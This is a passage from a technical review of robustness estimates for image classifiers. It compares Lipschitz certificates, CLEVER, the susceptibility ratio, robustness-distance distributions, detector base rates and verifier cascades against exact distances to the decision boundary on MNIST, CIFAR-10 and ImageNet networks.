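These radii are small. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by one grey level changes it by 55/255 in l2 norm, which is more than the smallest radius in the table.

On the full ImageNet collection, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classified 57.0% of unperturbed images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network of the same size, which classified only 41.0% of unperturbed images correctly and certified 22.4%. Even a radius of 1 is smaller than the change made by shifting every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by one grey level, which has an l2 size of 1.52.

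Limiting how fast the scores change therefore still lowers accuracy substantially on ImageNet. MobileNet, a small network from 2017 without such a limit, reached 70.6% in Weng and colleagues' experiments, well above both LipNeXt networks. Designers can also give up accuracy on unperturbed images to get larger certified radii. AOL, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022, classified only 71.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly but certified 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, more than the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt.

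### When the certificate equals the distance

For two classes, if the score difference f is 1-Lipschitz, then |f(x)| ≤ d(x), where d(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary. The certified radius |f(x)| is smaller than d(x) when f changes more slowly than the limit allows on the way to the boundary. The two are equal if |f| falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance along a straight path from x to the boundary, because that path has length |f(x)| and the boundary can be no further away.

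The distance function has this property, since its gradient has an l2 norm of 1 almost everywhere. For example, the distance from a point x outside the unit circle to the circle is ‖x‖ − 1, which grows by 1 for each unit x moves directly outward. Unitary-gradient networks are designed to have the same property. In their tutorial, Brau and colleagues call these models signed distance classifiers. If f is smooth and its gradient has norm 1 on an open set containing the boundary, then near the boundary f equals the distance to it, positive on one side and negative on the other. The certified radius there is exact, and no attack is needed to measure the distance.

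Without the smoothness condition, a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere does not guarantee that the certificate is exact. For example, with a single input x, the score 1 + |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. The score never reaches zero, so there is no boundary. At x = 2, the score of 3 is still a valid lower bound, but it is not the distance. Networks built from absolute values or ReLUs can have kinks of this kind.

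### CLEVER: estimating the constant from samples

Most networks were not built with a known constant. For these, Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, short for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, which estimates the local constant of a score difference from random samples. For one input and one rival class, it works as follows:

1. Choose a radius R and draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of that radius around the input.
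2. At each point, compute the gradient of the score difference by a backward pass and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms.
4. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
5. Fit a distribution with an upper end point to the maxima, and use the fitted end point as the estimate of L.
6. Divide the score difference at the input by this estimate. The CLEVER score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

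For an attack that may target any class, the score is the smallest over all rivals.

The fitted distribution is the reverse Weibull, for which the probability that a batch maximum is at most y is

G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and 1 for y ≥ a.

Here b sets the spread, c the shape, and a the end point. Statisticians have proved that if the suitably rescaled maximum of a batch converges to a non-trivial distribution as the batch grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull because it is the only one with an upper end point, which a gradient norm with a finite maximum also has.

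Suppose the score difference is 2, the largest sampled norm is 7.6 and the fitted end point is 8. The CLEVER score is then 2/8, or 0.25. Dividing by the largest sampled norm would give about 0.26, but the samples have probably missed the true maximum, and the fit corrects for this.

We don't know how well it corrects for this on any particular input. If the network is very steep in a region that takes up a billionth of the ball, there is about a 0.05% chance that any of 512,000 samples will land there. In the example, a norm of 20 in such a region would reduce the valid radius to 0.1, but the score would almost certainly stay at 0.25.

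High dimensions also make the samples cover the ball unevenly. Weng and colleagues set R to 5, and in a 3,072-dimensional l2 ball of that radius, fewer than one point in ten trillion lies within 4.95 of the centre. Almost every sample is therefore about 5 from the input. The attack distances on their CIFAR-10 networks averaged less than 0.3 when the attack could choose any target class, so almost no samples fall in the region near the input that matters most for the prediction.

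The theorem about maxima also doesn't quite apply to ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues prove that with one hidden layer, the gradient norm takes only a finite number of values. As the batches grow, their maximum settles on the largest of these values, which leaves only a trivial distribution to fit. The fitted curve may still describe the maxima well for batches of 1,024. In every setting they tried, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject it for at least 93% of the images. But the test compares the curve only with the sampled maxima, and the end point lies beyond them.

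Weng and colleagues compared the scores with the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for small perturbations. On an ordinary convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average l2 score was 0.072 and the average attack distance was 0.195. The score was usually below the attack distance on ImageNet networks too. On Inception-v3, however, the score exceeded the attack distance for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on the target class, so it cannot have been a lower bound for those images.

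Some average scores show the same error. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with the runner-up as the target, the average l2 score was 0.599, more than twice the average attack distance of 0.262. A score below the attack distance is only weak evidence that it is a valid lower bound, since the true distance may be smaller than both. CLEVER was still a large improvement on an older method that estimates L from the slopes between pairs of sampled points. With the runner-up as the target, that method gave an average of 2.195 on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where the attack distance was 0.188.

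CLEVER also takes much more computation than the other proxies. On a 2017 graphics processor, one batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3, so 500 batches for one image and one rival would take 24 and 74 minutes. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches were usually enough.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argues that sampled gradients can miss a network's sensitivity completely. The argument starts with a fragile network g and puts a staircase function in front of it:

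f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(cx)/c,

where "ceil" rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, h rounds each value up to one of the grey levels of an 8-bit image. Images already stored in that format pass through unchanged, so the network's predictions on them stay the same.

Between steps, h is flat. A randomly drawn point almost never falls exactly on a step, so every sampled gradient is zero, as is the estimate of L. The quotient then has no finite value, and CLEVER returns its maximum score, R. Yet perturbations that move values by whole grey levels fool f at least as easily as they fool g, and f can even be more fragile, because the slightest increase moves a value that is exactly on a grey level to the next one.

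A staircase function has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theory behind CLEVER doesn't cover it. To address this, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. If the ramp takes up a share p of each step, its slope is 1/p. As p shrinks, the true Lipschitz constant grows, while the chance that a sample lands on a ramp approaches zero.

For images of 3,072 values each, CLEVER's 512,000 samples contain about 1.6 billion values. For a 99% chance that none of them lands on a ramp, the ramps could take up only about six trillionths of each step. At ordinary pixel values, 32-bit numbers cannot represent anything so narrow, so on a computer the function would become a staircase again. If the ramps were wider, some samples would land on them, and the steep gradients there would lower the score. The construction still shows mathematically that no fixed number of samples is enough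 for every Lipschitz function.

Goodfellow also argues that every function a computer calculates is a staircase. Computers round numbers to a limited number of bits, so any function that isn't constant changes in jumps and strictly has no Lipschitz constant. A unit whose response has levelled off, such as a sigmoid with a very large input, can also have a gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A user who gets a high CLEVER score therefore cannot tell whether the network is robust or the computer has rounded its gradients to zero.

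### The reply

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) answers that CLEVER is meant for evaluators who can see how the network processes its input. Such evaluators can work around the staircase with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the staircase as usual in the forward pass but, in the backward pass, treats it as if it left the input unchanged. The sampled gradient is then that of g at the rounded input, and it is not zero.

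They also dispute that rounding alone would hide the gradients. CLEVER computes gradients with backward passes, which apply the rules of calculus to each layer. It does not compare the outputs for two nearly identical inputs, where rounding could erase the difference. It also uses logits, which avoids the flat regions of the softmax, and samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region with misleading gradients.

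To test BPDA, they measured l2 scores for 100 ImageNet images on DenseNet-121. They repeated the test after adding a step before the network that either reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3 or applied JPEG compression. Both operations have uninformative gradients.

| Target class | No operation | 3-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
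| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

With BPDA, the operations lowered the scores by 19% to 28%, whereas the staircase argument predicts that the scores would jump to the maximum without it. This shows that an evaluator who knows about a masking operation can keep it from inflating the score.

The resulting number is not a bound for the network that includes the operation, because BPDA measures the slope of g while the combined function still jumps. A tiny change that pushes several values over a step can shift each of them by a full level before they reach g, and at 3 bits a level is 32/255. The reply also does not solve the problem of silent failure, because BPDA works only when the evaluator has identified what to bypass. Goodfellow had already conceded that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates when the user knows what hides the gradients and can remove it. The reply does not refute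 the remaining objection, stated in the abstract, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound".

The same paper proposes a second-order CLEVER score for networks with smooth activations. The method samples the norm of the Hessian in the ball, estimates its largest value in the same way, and puts that estimate into the curvature formula for a certified radius. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, the second-order score was higher than the first-order score for 82% of the images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. Both scores were on average below the average attack distance for every type of target. The second-order score is not guaranteed to be a safe radius either, because its limit on curvature is estimated from samples.

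### The susceptibility ratio

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) measures sensitivity with an attack instead of random gradients. The attack takes five gradient steps to find a perturbation of fixed size that changes the network's output as much as possible. The network's susceptibility ratio, Ψ, is the geometric mean, over many inputs and perturbation sizes, of the size of the output change divided by the size of the perturbation. Ψ was between 781 and 893 for five standard image classifiers, residual networks with 18 to 152 layers.

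Kent then estimates a radius by dividing the distance to the nearest tie between logits by Ψ. In Kent's example, the logits are 2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.1. To reach the nearest tie, the top two logits each move by 0.75, to 1.35. Kent measures size as the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the distance is √(1.125/5), or 0.474. With Ψ = 25, the estimated radius is 0.019. Apart from the rescaled norm, the estimate has the same formula as the certificate m/(√2 L), with Ψ in place of L.

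The substitution removes the guarantee, because a certificate needs the largest rate of change that any perturbation can cause. Each of Kent's ratios comes from one perturbation, so it can't exceed that maximum and may be smaller. Averaging the ratios then understates the sensitivity of the most sensitive inputs. If three inputs have ratios of 5, 25 and 125, their geometric mean Ψ is 25, and the estimated radius for the most sensitive input is five times what its own ratio would give. Kent states that the method substantially overestimates the certified radius because it uses a geometric mean where a maximum is needed.

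Kent still considers the estimate useful as a larger radius within which the network is "highly probably immune from attack". Supporting that claim would require a measured failure rate at the estimated radius, which the worked example does not include. There is better evidence for using Ψ to compare networks. Among the convolutional networks Kent built for the study, those with a higher Ψ tended to have lower accuracy under attack (correlation −0.911 at a perturbation size of 0.01). Within a single network, Ψ is the same for every input, so the estimated radii rank the inputs exactly as their logit margins do.

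## How do the estimates differ between robust and non-robust inputs?

Inputs' distances to the decision boundary spread over a continuous range rather than falling into two separate groups, and the choice of ε determines which inputs count as robust. A proxy is most likely to misjudge whether an input is robust when the input's distance is close to ε, so the number of errors depends partly on how many inputs have distances near ε.

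### Measuring distances over a set of images

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured the distribution of these distances for 12 fully connected ReLU networks trained on the MNIST digits, with test accuracies from 75.7% to 99.6%. For each network they used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding any that the network misclassified. They measured distance in the l-infinity norm and called it critical epsilon.

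They use a complete verifier to search 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. If the verifier proves an image robust at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, they record 0.003. The recorded value is a certified radius, and the true distance lies between the two values. If the verifier runs out of time or memory on the values in between, they still record the largest proven value, but the interval is wider.

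The search runs two queries at once, for example at 0.13 and 0.27. If the verifier proves the image robust at 0.27, the program cancels the query at 0.13, because the image must be robust there too. If it finds a counterexample at 0.13, the program cancels the query at 0.27, because the same counterexample applies. This search took an average of 1.9 hours per training image, compared with 2.7 hours for ordinary binary search. Only 61 of the 2,301 searches on training and test images failed to settle a query that mattered for the result.

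The networks' average distances on training images ranged from 0.030 to 0.073, or about 8/255 to 19/255. Which network is more robust can depend on ε. At ε = 0.012, net was robust on all of its correctly classified training images, and relu_4_1024 was robust on 93% of its own. At ε = 0.04, net was robust on 49% and relu_4_1024 on 66%.

The networks also differ in which images are close to the decision boundary. The Spearman correlation between two networks' rankings of the images averaged 0.55 across pairs on training images and 0.39 on test images. For net and relu_4_1024, it was only 0.13 on test images.

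### Where a log-normal curve fits

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. Its values are always positive, and its distribution has a long tail of large values. For example, the distances for the network relu_9_200 had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with that mean and standard deviation has a median of 0.064, with 5% of the images below 0.028 and 5% above 0.144.

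Bosman and colleagues compared the measured distances with log-normal distributions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. At the 5% significance level, the test rejected the log-normal shape for only one of the 12 networks, net_256x4. Liu and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the distances for some networks looked normal rather than log-normal.

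Passing this test is weak evidence because, with 100 images, the standard test rejects a curve only if the gap exceeds about 14 percentage points, so other shapes could pass too. When Bosman and colleagues measured another 400 images on five of the networks, the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test, which they call overly conservative for large samples and for values on a grid. But the test also detects real departures more easily in a larger sample, since with 400 images a gap of 7 points is enough to reject the curve. The distances for the two samples were very similar, so the curve may still be a useful approximation.

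The log-normal curve described above is least reliable for the smallest distances. On relu_9_200, the smallest value recorded for the 95 correctly classified training images was 0.003, which normally means a true distance below 0.005. Under the log-normal curve, each image has about a one in seven million chance of being that close to the boundary. This barely affects the test, because a single image shifts the cumulative curve by only about one percentage point.

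### Training and test images

The same test found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks. However, the average distance was smaller on the test images for ten of them and equal for the other two. Those ten results are not independent, because the networks shared the same images. But with samples of 100, a gap must be about 19 percentage points to be significant, so the test can't rule out a modest difference.

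In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) tested three of the MNIST networks on about 1,000 training images and about 1,000 test images. They did find a significant difference between training and test distances for the network `net`. Distances on training images are therefore a reasonable first estimate for new images, but they may be slightly too large.

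### What adversarial training changes

Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST networks on images perturbed by up to 0.2 with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and by up to 0.3 with projected gradient descent (PGD). The distances in the table are for training images.

| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean distance | Smallest distance | Log-normal shape rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
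| nn | Ordinary | 75.7% | 0.030 | 0.001 | No |
| nn | FGSM | 91.0% | 0.188 | 0.001 | Yes |
| nn | PGD | 80.2% | 0.270 | 0.017 | Yes |
| relu_4_1024 | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.073 | 0.005 | No |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM | 97.8% | 0.244 | 0.077 | Yes |
| relu_4_1024 | PGD | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.017 | On test images only |

Adversarial training raised the average distance to the boundary by a factor of three to nine, but some images stayed close to it. After PGD training, the closest training image for relu_4_1024 was 0.017 from the boundary, about a seventeenth of the average.

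The log-normal shape mostly disappeared, possibly because the distances cluster around the perturbation limits used in training. The new averages are fairly close to those limits, but Bosman and colleagues do not establish the cause. Unfinished queries are unlikely to be the reason, because the certified radius and the smallest counterexample were only 0.003 apart on average.

On German traffic signs, one network showed the opposite pattern. The test rejected a log-normal shape after ordinary training but not after adversarial training. This evidence is weaker because between 25% and 85% of the searches on the two fully connected traffic-sign networks left some queries near the boundary unresolved.

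For larger networks, the shape is largely unknown. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, the verifier resolved no queries for 47% of the test images. For the rest, the gap between the certified radius and the smallest counterexample averaged 0.046, or about 12/255. This exceeds the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, so the searches often could not determine whether an image was robust at that budget.

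### One number for a whole distribution

Robust accuracy fixes ε and reports the share of robust inputs. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, propose the reverse, which is to fix the share of non-robust inputs one will accept, σ, and report the matching ε. They call the result the robustness margin, although it is a distance and has no direct connection with the logit margin. It is the value ε_σ for which

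P(boundary distance < ε_σ) = σ,

taken over correctly classified inputs. With σ = 0.05, it is the fifth percentile of the distances, which is 0.028 for the log-normal curve in the example above.

There are two ways to compute a confidence interval for the σ-quantile of the distances. One sorts the measured distances and makes no assumption about their distribution. With 100 images and σ = 0.05, the 95% interval runs from the second-smallest distance to the eleventh-smallest. The other assumes the distances are log-normal and calculates the interval from the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. This interval is usually narrower because it uses every measured distance, not just the smallest few.

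Kielhöfer and colleagues compared the two methods on three MNIST networks by drawing samples of 10 to 850 distances from those they had already measured. The log-normal method needed about 100 images to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and the sorting method needed at least 200. With fewer images, the intervals for the two networks usually overlapped, so the comparison was inconclusive rather than wrong. Below 20 images, however, the sorting method often rated one of two equally robust networks as more robust.

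The log-normal method is accurate only if its curve fits well at small distances, where there are the fewest data. The method's intervals overlapped the reference value even for net_256x4, one of the three networks, for which Bosman and colleagues had rejected the log-normal shape, but a wide interval can easily overlap the reference value. None of the three networks was adversarially trained, and the sorting method is the safer choice for networks that are.

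### Small logit margins and small perturbations

In 2017, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues proposed an explanation for why so many inputs lie very close to the boundary. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, start from the assumption that the logits change linearly under a small perturbation, an approach known as linear response. The argument has four steps:

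1. For each rival class, the perturbation size that closes the gap is the score difference divided by the rate at which the attack shrinks it.
2. The rates vary between inputs, but the argument replaces them with their averages over the dataset.
3. The runner-up is nearly always the first rival to overtake the predicted class. This was true of more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with perturbations below 50/255. An input therefore changes class at size ε if its logit margin is below aε, where a is a constant for the network.
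4. If the logits behave like independent draws from one distribution, the density of logit margins near zero is roughly constant and greater than zero. The share of inputs with a margin below aε is then proportional to ε.

Doubling a small ε should double the number of inputs that change class. For the third-ranked class's score to be very close to the top score, the second-ranked class's score must lie between them. This requires two scores to be close to the top score instead of one, so the share of inputs for which it happens grows with ε².

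Cubuk and colleagues tested the prediction by measuring how much an attack reduces accuracy. For FGSM and PGD, the drop in accuracy grew as ε to a power between 0.9 and 1.3, close to the predicted 1. This held for linear classifiers, small MNIST networks, large ImageNet networks, and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels and tested on its training images. For an attack that aims for the least likely class, the power was between 1.8 and 2.5.

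On ImageNet, the law held for perturbations below a fifth of a grey level, or about 0.0008. At that size, FGSM already lowered accuracy by 10 to 25 percentage points, even on networks adversarially trained with the methods of the time.

The evidence supports only part of the argument. A power of 1 follows whenever the density of distances is above zero at the boundary, whatever the reason, so the measured powers don't confirm the assumption about independent logits. Later work gives some support to using average rates in step 2. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the logit margin mostly ranks distances correctly on 30 of 32 adversarially trained networks, but not on the other two.

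A log-normal distribution of distances would contradict the argument, because its density falls to zero at the boundary. The MNIST measurements can't show whether the density does this, because their grid starts at 0.001 and 100 images include very few small distances. The unexpectedly close image on relu_9_200 is evidence against the log-normal curve for that network, but one image can't establish a constant density.

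Larger logit margins also don't guarantee larger distances. Cubuk and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes a network towards more confident predictions, which made small margins rarer. The networks became more resistant to attacks that used their own gradients, but not significantly more resistant to black-box attacks, which don't use those gradients.

### Correct and misclassified inputs

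A misclassified image can still be robust if it is far from the decision boundary, because the network keeps giving the same wrong answer when the image changes. But most misclassified images lie closer to the boundary than most correctly classified ones. Yan and Weng, whose distance estimates follow a single gradient direction, measured this on ResNet18, a residual network. They trained it normally, adversarially with a budget of 0.001, and with a reversed version of adversarial training that perturbs training images to lower the loss.

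| Training | Median distance, correct (×10⁻⁴) | Median distance, misclassified (×10⁻⁴) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 0.825 |

Here the AUROC measures how well the distance separates misclassified images from correct ones. Adversarial training nearly quadrupled the median distance for correct images and nearly tripled it for misclassified ones, but the AUROC hardly changed. Multiplying every distance by the same factor would preserve the order of the images, and therefore the AUROC. The medians grew by different factors, but they describe only the middle of each group, and the groups can still overlap when their medians move apart.

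Even after adversarial training, the median distance for correctly classified images was only 0.0033, less than one grey level. Almost all the images would therefore count as non-robust at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, whether or not the network classified them correctly. A detector for misclassified images needs a much lower cut-off than a detector for images that are non-robust at that budget.

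Yan and Weng developed a training method to separate the groups further. It applies adversarial training to the training images that the network currently classifies correctly, which pushes them away from the boundary, and reversed training to the misclassified ones, which pulls them closer. They report that the false-positive rate at 95% detection fell by up to 22% compared with earlier methods. This makes distance a better warning of wrong answers, but part of the improvement comes from deliberately making some inputs less robust.

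### Differences between classes and groups

A network can be about equally accurate on every class and still be much less robust on some of them. On the MNIST network net, test accuracy varied only from 96.8% to 99.0% across digits. Bosman, Münz and colleagues measured the distances for 100 training and 100 test images of each digit, and found that the distributions differed significantly for most pairs of digits. With 45 pairs and a 5% significance level, one would expect only two or three significant differences by chance.

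The pattern was different in each of the three networks. One network could be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit, so choosing a network by its overall average robustness may be a mistake if some classes matter more than others.

Bosman, Münz and colleagues also measured how far an image of a 9 must move before the network labels it as a particular other digit. The smallest of these distances is the ordinary boundary distance. The distances often differed significantly between target digits, which matters when some mistakes are worse than others. For example, mistaking a 130 km/h speed-limit sign for a stop sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign.

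Robustness can also differ between groups of people. In face-image datasets, Nanda and colleagues (2020) found that predictions were less robust for some groups defined by attributes such as race or gender, which they called robustness bias. If a detector uses one cut-off for everyone, both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate can differ between these groups.

### What overlap does to a cut-off

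Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 images are non-robust at some ε, and a detector flags every image whose proxy value is below a cut-off. If it catches 95% of the non-robust images and wrongly flags 20% of the robust ones, it flags 5,000 images, of which 3,800 are non-robust and 1,200 are robust.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 3,800 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Robust | 1,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
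| Total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 5,000 passed images, 200 (4%) are non-robust. Of the 5,000 flagged images, 1,200 (24%) are robust. Because the two groups' proxy values overlap, a higher cut-off catches more of the 200 missed images but also flags more robust ones, and a lower cut-off does the reverse.

The 4% is not a property of the detector alone. Let π be the share of non-robust images in the whole set, called the base rate, D the share of non-robust images that the detector catches, and F the share of robust images that it flags. The share of non-robust images among those that pass is

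π(1 − D) / [π(1 − D) + (1 − π)(1 − F)].

With D = 95% and F = 20%, the detector divides the odds that an image is non-robust by 16 when it lets the image pass. The outcome still depends on the odds at the start:

| Non-robust images in the whole set | Passed, out of 10,000 | Non-robust among the passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,250 | 0.7% |
| 40% | 5,000 | 4.0% |
| 70% | 2,750 | 12.7% |
| 90% | 1,250 | 36.0% |

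The base rate can change a great deal with ε, even for the same network. For net, none of the correctly classified training images were non-robust at ε = 0.012, but 51% were at ε = 0.04. The base rate can also differ between classes or groups, so a pass may be much less reliable for one class than for another, even if D and F are the same for both.

In practice, D and F change too, because they depend on how many images lie close to ε, where a small error in the proxy can put an image on the wrong side. A detector tested on images far from ε will seem more accurate than it is on images near ε. A user who changes the perturbation budget, the network or the source of the images therefore needs to measure D, F and the base rate again.

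### Cascades of cheap and costly checks

Fast checks can also reduce the work of a slow verifier without adding errors, provided that each check is a proof. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) runs several incomplete verifiers from fastest to slowest and stops as soon as one proves the image robust. The first uses linear programming, which is fast but gives loose bounds. The second uses semidefinite programming, which usually gives tighter bounds but is much slower. An image needs only one proof, so the cascade certifies every image that any of its verifiers can certify.

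If the first verifier takes time T₁ per image and certifies a share s of N images, and the second takes T₂, the total time is

N T₁ + (1 − s) N T₂.

Using both verifiers takes less time than using the second alone when s is greater than T₁/T₂. For example, if the first verifier takes a twentieth of the time the second does, running it first saves time once it certifies more than 5% of the images. The formula assumes that the second verifier takes about as long per image on the remaining images as on the whole set.

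In one MNIST experiment, the cascade cut the total time from 156 to 72 minutes and raised the share of certified images from 22% to 36%. The linear verifier certified 14% of the images. Skipping the semidefinite verifier on 14% of images would normally save much less time, so it was probably unusually slow on these. Maleki and colleagues note that the semidefinite verifier often failed to converge, which also explains how the looser method could certify images that the tighter one missed. The upper limit on the share of robust images was 48%, so at least some of the uncertified images remained undecided. The two networks they tested each had only 500 hidden units, so the savings may differ on larger ones.

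A proxy can't replace the first verifier in such a cascade, because a high value doesn't prove that an input is robust, but it can help choose which tool to try first. In the example with 10,000 images, 96% of the passed images are robust, so a program could send them to a verifier first. It could send the flagged images to an attack first, since 76% of them are non-robust and the attack may quickly find a counterexample. Any image that one tool fails to settle would go to the other. If the proxy sorted an image wrongly, the program might take longer but would not give a false guarantee. If the program accepted the passed images without a proof, it would accept 200 non-robust ones.

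## How closely do the estimates follow verified distances?

Researchers know the exact distance to the decision boundary only for small networks. On those networks, attacks overestimate the distance by roughly 2% to 19% on average, and CLEVER, the score based on sampled gradients, estimates it at a little over half its true value. None of the studies that measured these errors tested the logit margin or the linearised distance. For larger networks, the only proven value to compare estimates with is usually a certified radius, which depends on the verifier as well as on the boundary.

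### Attack distances and exact distances

Carlini, Katz and colleagues made an early comparison in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017). They trained a network with about 20,000 weights on MNIST digits and chose ten test images. For each image and each of the nine other digits, they looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the network classify the image as that digit, which gives 90 cases per network and norm. The Carlini–Wagner attack supplied a first perturbation. Reluplex, a complete verifier, then narrowed the interval between the largest size proved safe and the smallest size known to work until it was less than 0.001 wide. The researchers repeated the test on an adversarially trained copy of the network.

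The table gives averages over the cases that Reluplex finished. The last column averages the percentage improvements in the individual cases, so it can differ from the percentage improvement calculated from the two averages.

| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Attack distance | Shortest distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
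| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

In l1, Reluplex finished only six cases on the ordinary network, too few for a useful average.

Individual errors were often much larger than these averages. In many cases, the shortest perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced the largest errors to the start of the search, where the gradient pointed away from the nearest adversarial example and towards a more distant one. A small initial step in the right direction fixed these errors, but random initial steps did not help much.

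When the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly for other targets too. For the image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the shortest l-infinity perturbations were 21% to 47% shorter than the attack's. Taking the smallest distance over all targets does not remove an error that the targets share, so such an image would appear too far from the boundary in any ranking based on the attack.

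The comparison also leaves out many of the images furthest from the boundary, evidently because Reluplex ran out of time on them more often. On the ordinary network, the l-infinity attack distance averaged 0.042 for the 38 cases Reluplex finished and about 0.078 for the other 52. The errors for the most robust images are therefore unknown.

The attack nevertheless estimated the effect of adversarial training accurately, because it overestimated both networks' average distances by a similar percentage. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, the average exact distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average attack distance rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3.

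*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, by Marro and Lombardi, describes a much larger test. They used 18 small networks with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, half trained on MNIST and half on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they combined three architectures with ordinary training and two kinds of adversarial training. They ran seven methods, including DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, on 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images, and kept the shortest l-infinity perturbation for each image. They computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, a 2019 tool by Tjeng and colleagues that solves the problem as a mixed-integer program.

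The best attack distance was on average 4.1% too large on MNIST and 2.2% too large on CIFAR-10. The error was smaller than one grey level for 80% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases. An error this small is easy to achieve when the boundary is close, because a 2.2% error reaches a full grey level only when the distance exceeds 45/255.

Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line relating the attack distance to the exact distance. On average, the line accounted for 99.2% of the variation (R²) on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. They point out that a predictable error does little harm. If an attack always overestimates by 10%, dividing its result by 1.1 gives the exact distance. When the error varies between images, the corrected value may be too small or too large, so it is no longer an upper bound.

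More computation did not make the attacks more predictable. A faster set of attack parameters gave average errors of 4.7% and 2.0%, with R² values of 0.990 and 0.998. The faster attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, whereas the whole experiment with the slower attacks and MIPVerify took about 45,000 core-hours, or about 1.1 core-hours for each pair of image and network.

The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. Leaving out random noise and the fast gradient sign method made almost no difference. A pool of three attacks (the basic iterative method, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner) still had an R² of 0.988 on MNIST with the slower parameters, but only 0.935 on CIFAR-10.

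These results are strong evidence for small networks, but Marro and Lombardi left out the 12% of MNIST cases and 16% of CIFAR-10 cases in which MIPVerify did not establish the exact minimum. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak classifiers, with accuracies between 32% and 56%, because larger networks would have taken the solver too long.

### CLEVER and certified radii on the same images

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Weng, Zhang and others, introduces Fast-Lin, which computes a certified radius in a few milliseconds on small networks. The paper compares Fast-Lin with CLEVER, the Carlini–Wagner attack and exact distances from Reluplex on the same images, using two MNIST networks with 20 units in each hidden layer. Weng and Zhang had also worked on CLEVER.

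The table gives average l-infinity distances over 100 test images, with the time Reluplex took per image. Each distance is to the boundary with one target class.

| Layers | Target class | Certified (Fast-Lin) | CLEVER | Exact | Attack | Time for exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Runner-up | 0.019 | 0.024 | 0.041 | 0.044 | 134 s |
| 2 | Random | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.078 | 0.081 | 38 s |
| 2 | Least likely | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 360 s |
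| 3 | Runner-up | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 4.7 h |
| 3 | Random | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 11.6 h |
| 3 | Least likely | 0.030 | 0.057 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 12.6 h |

The attack overestimated the average exact distance by 4% to 6% on the two-layer network and by 7% to 19% on the three-layer one. The average certified radius was 29% to 46% of the exact distance, and the percentage was lower on the three-layer network. Adding a layer of 20 units also increased the time needed to compute the exact distance from minutes to hours.

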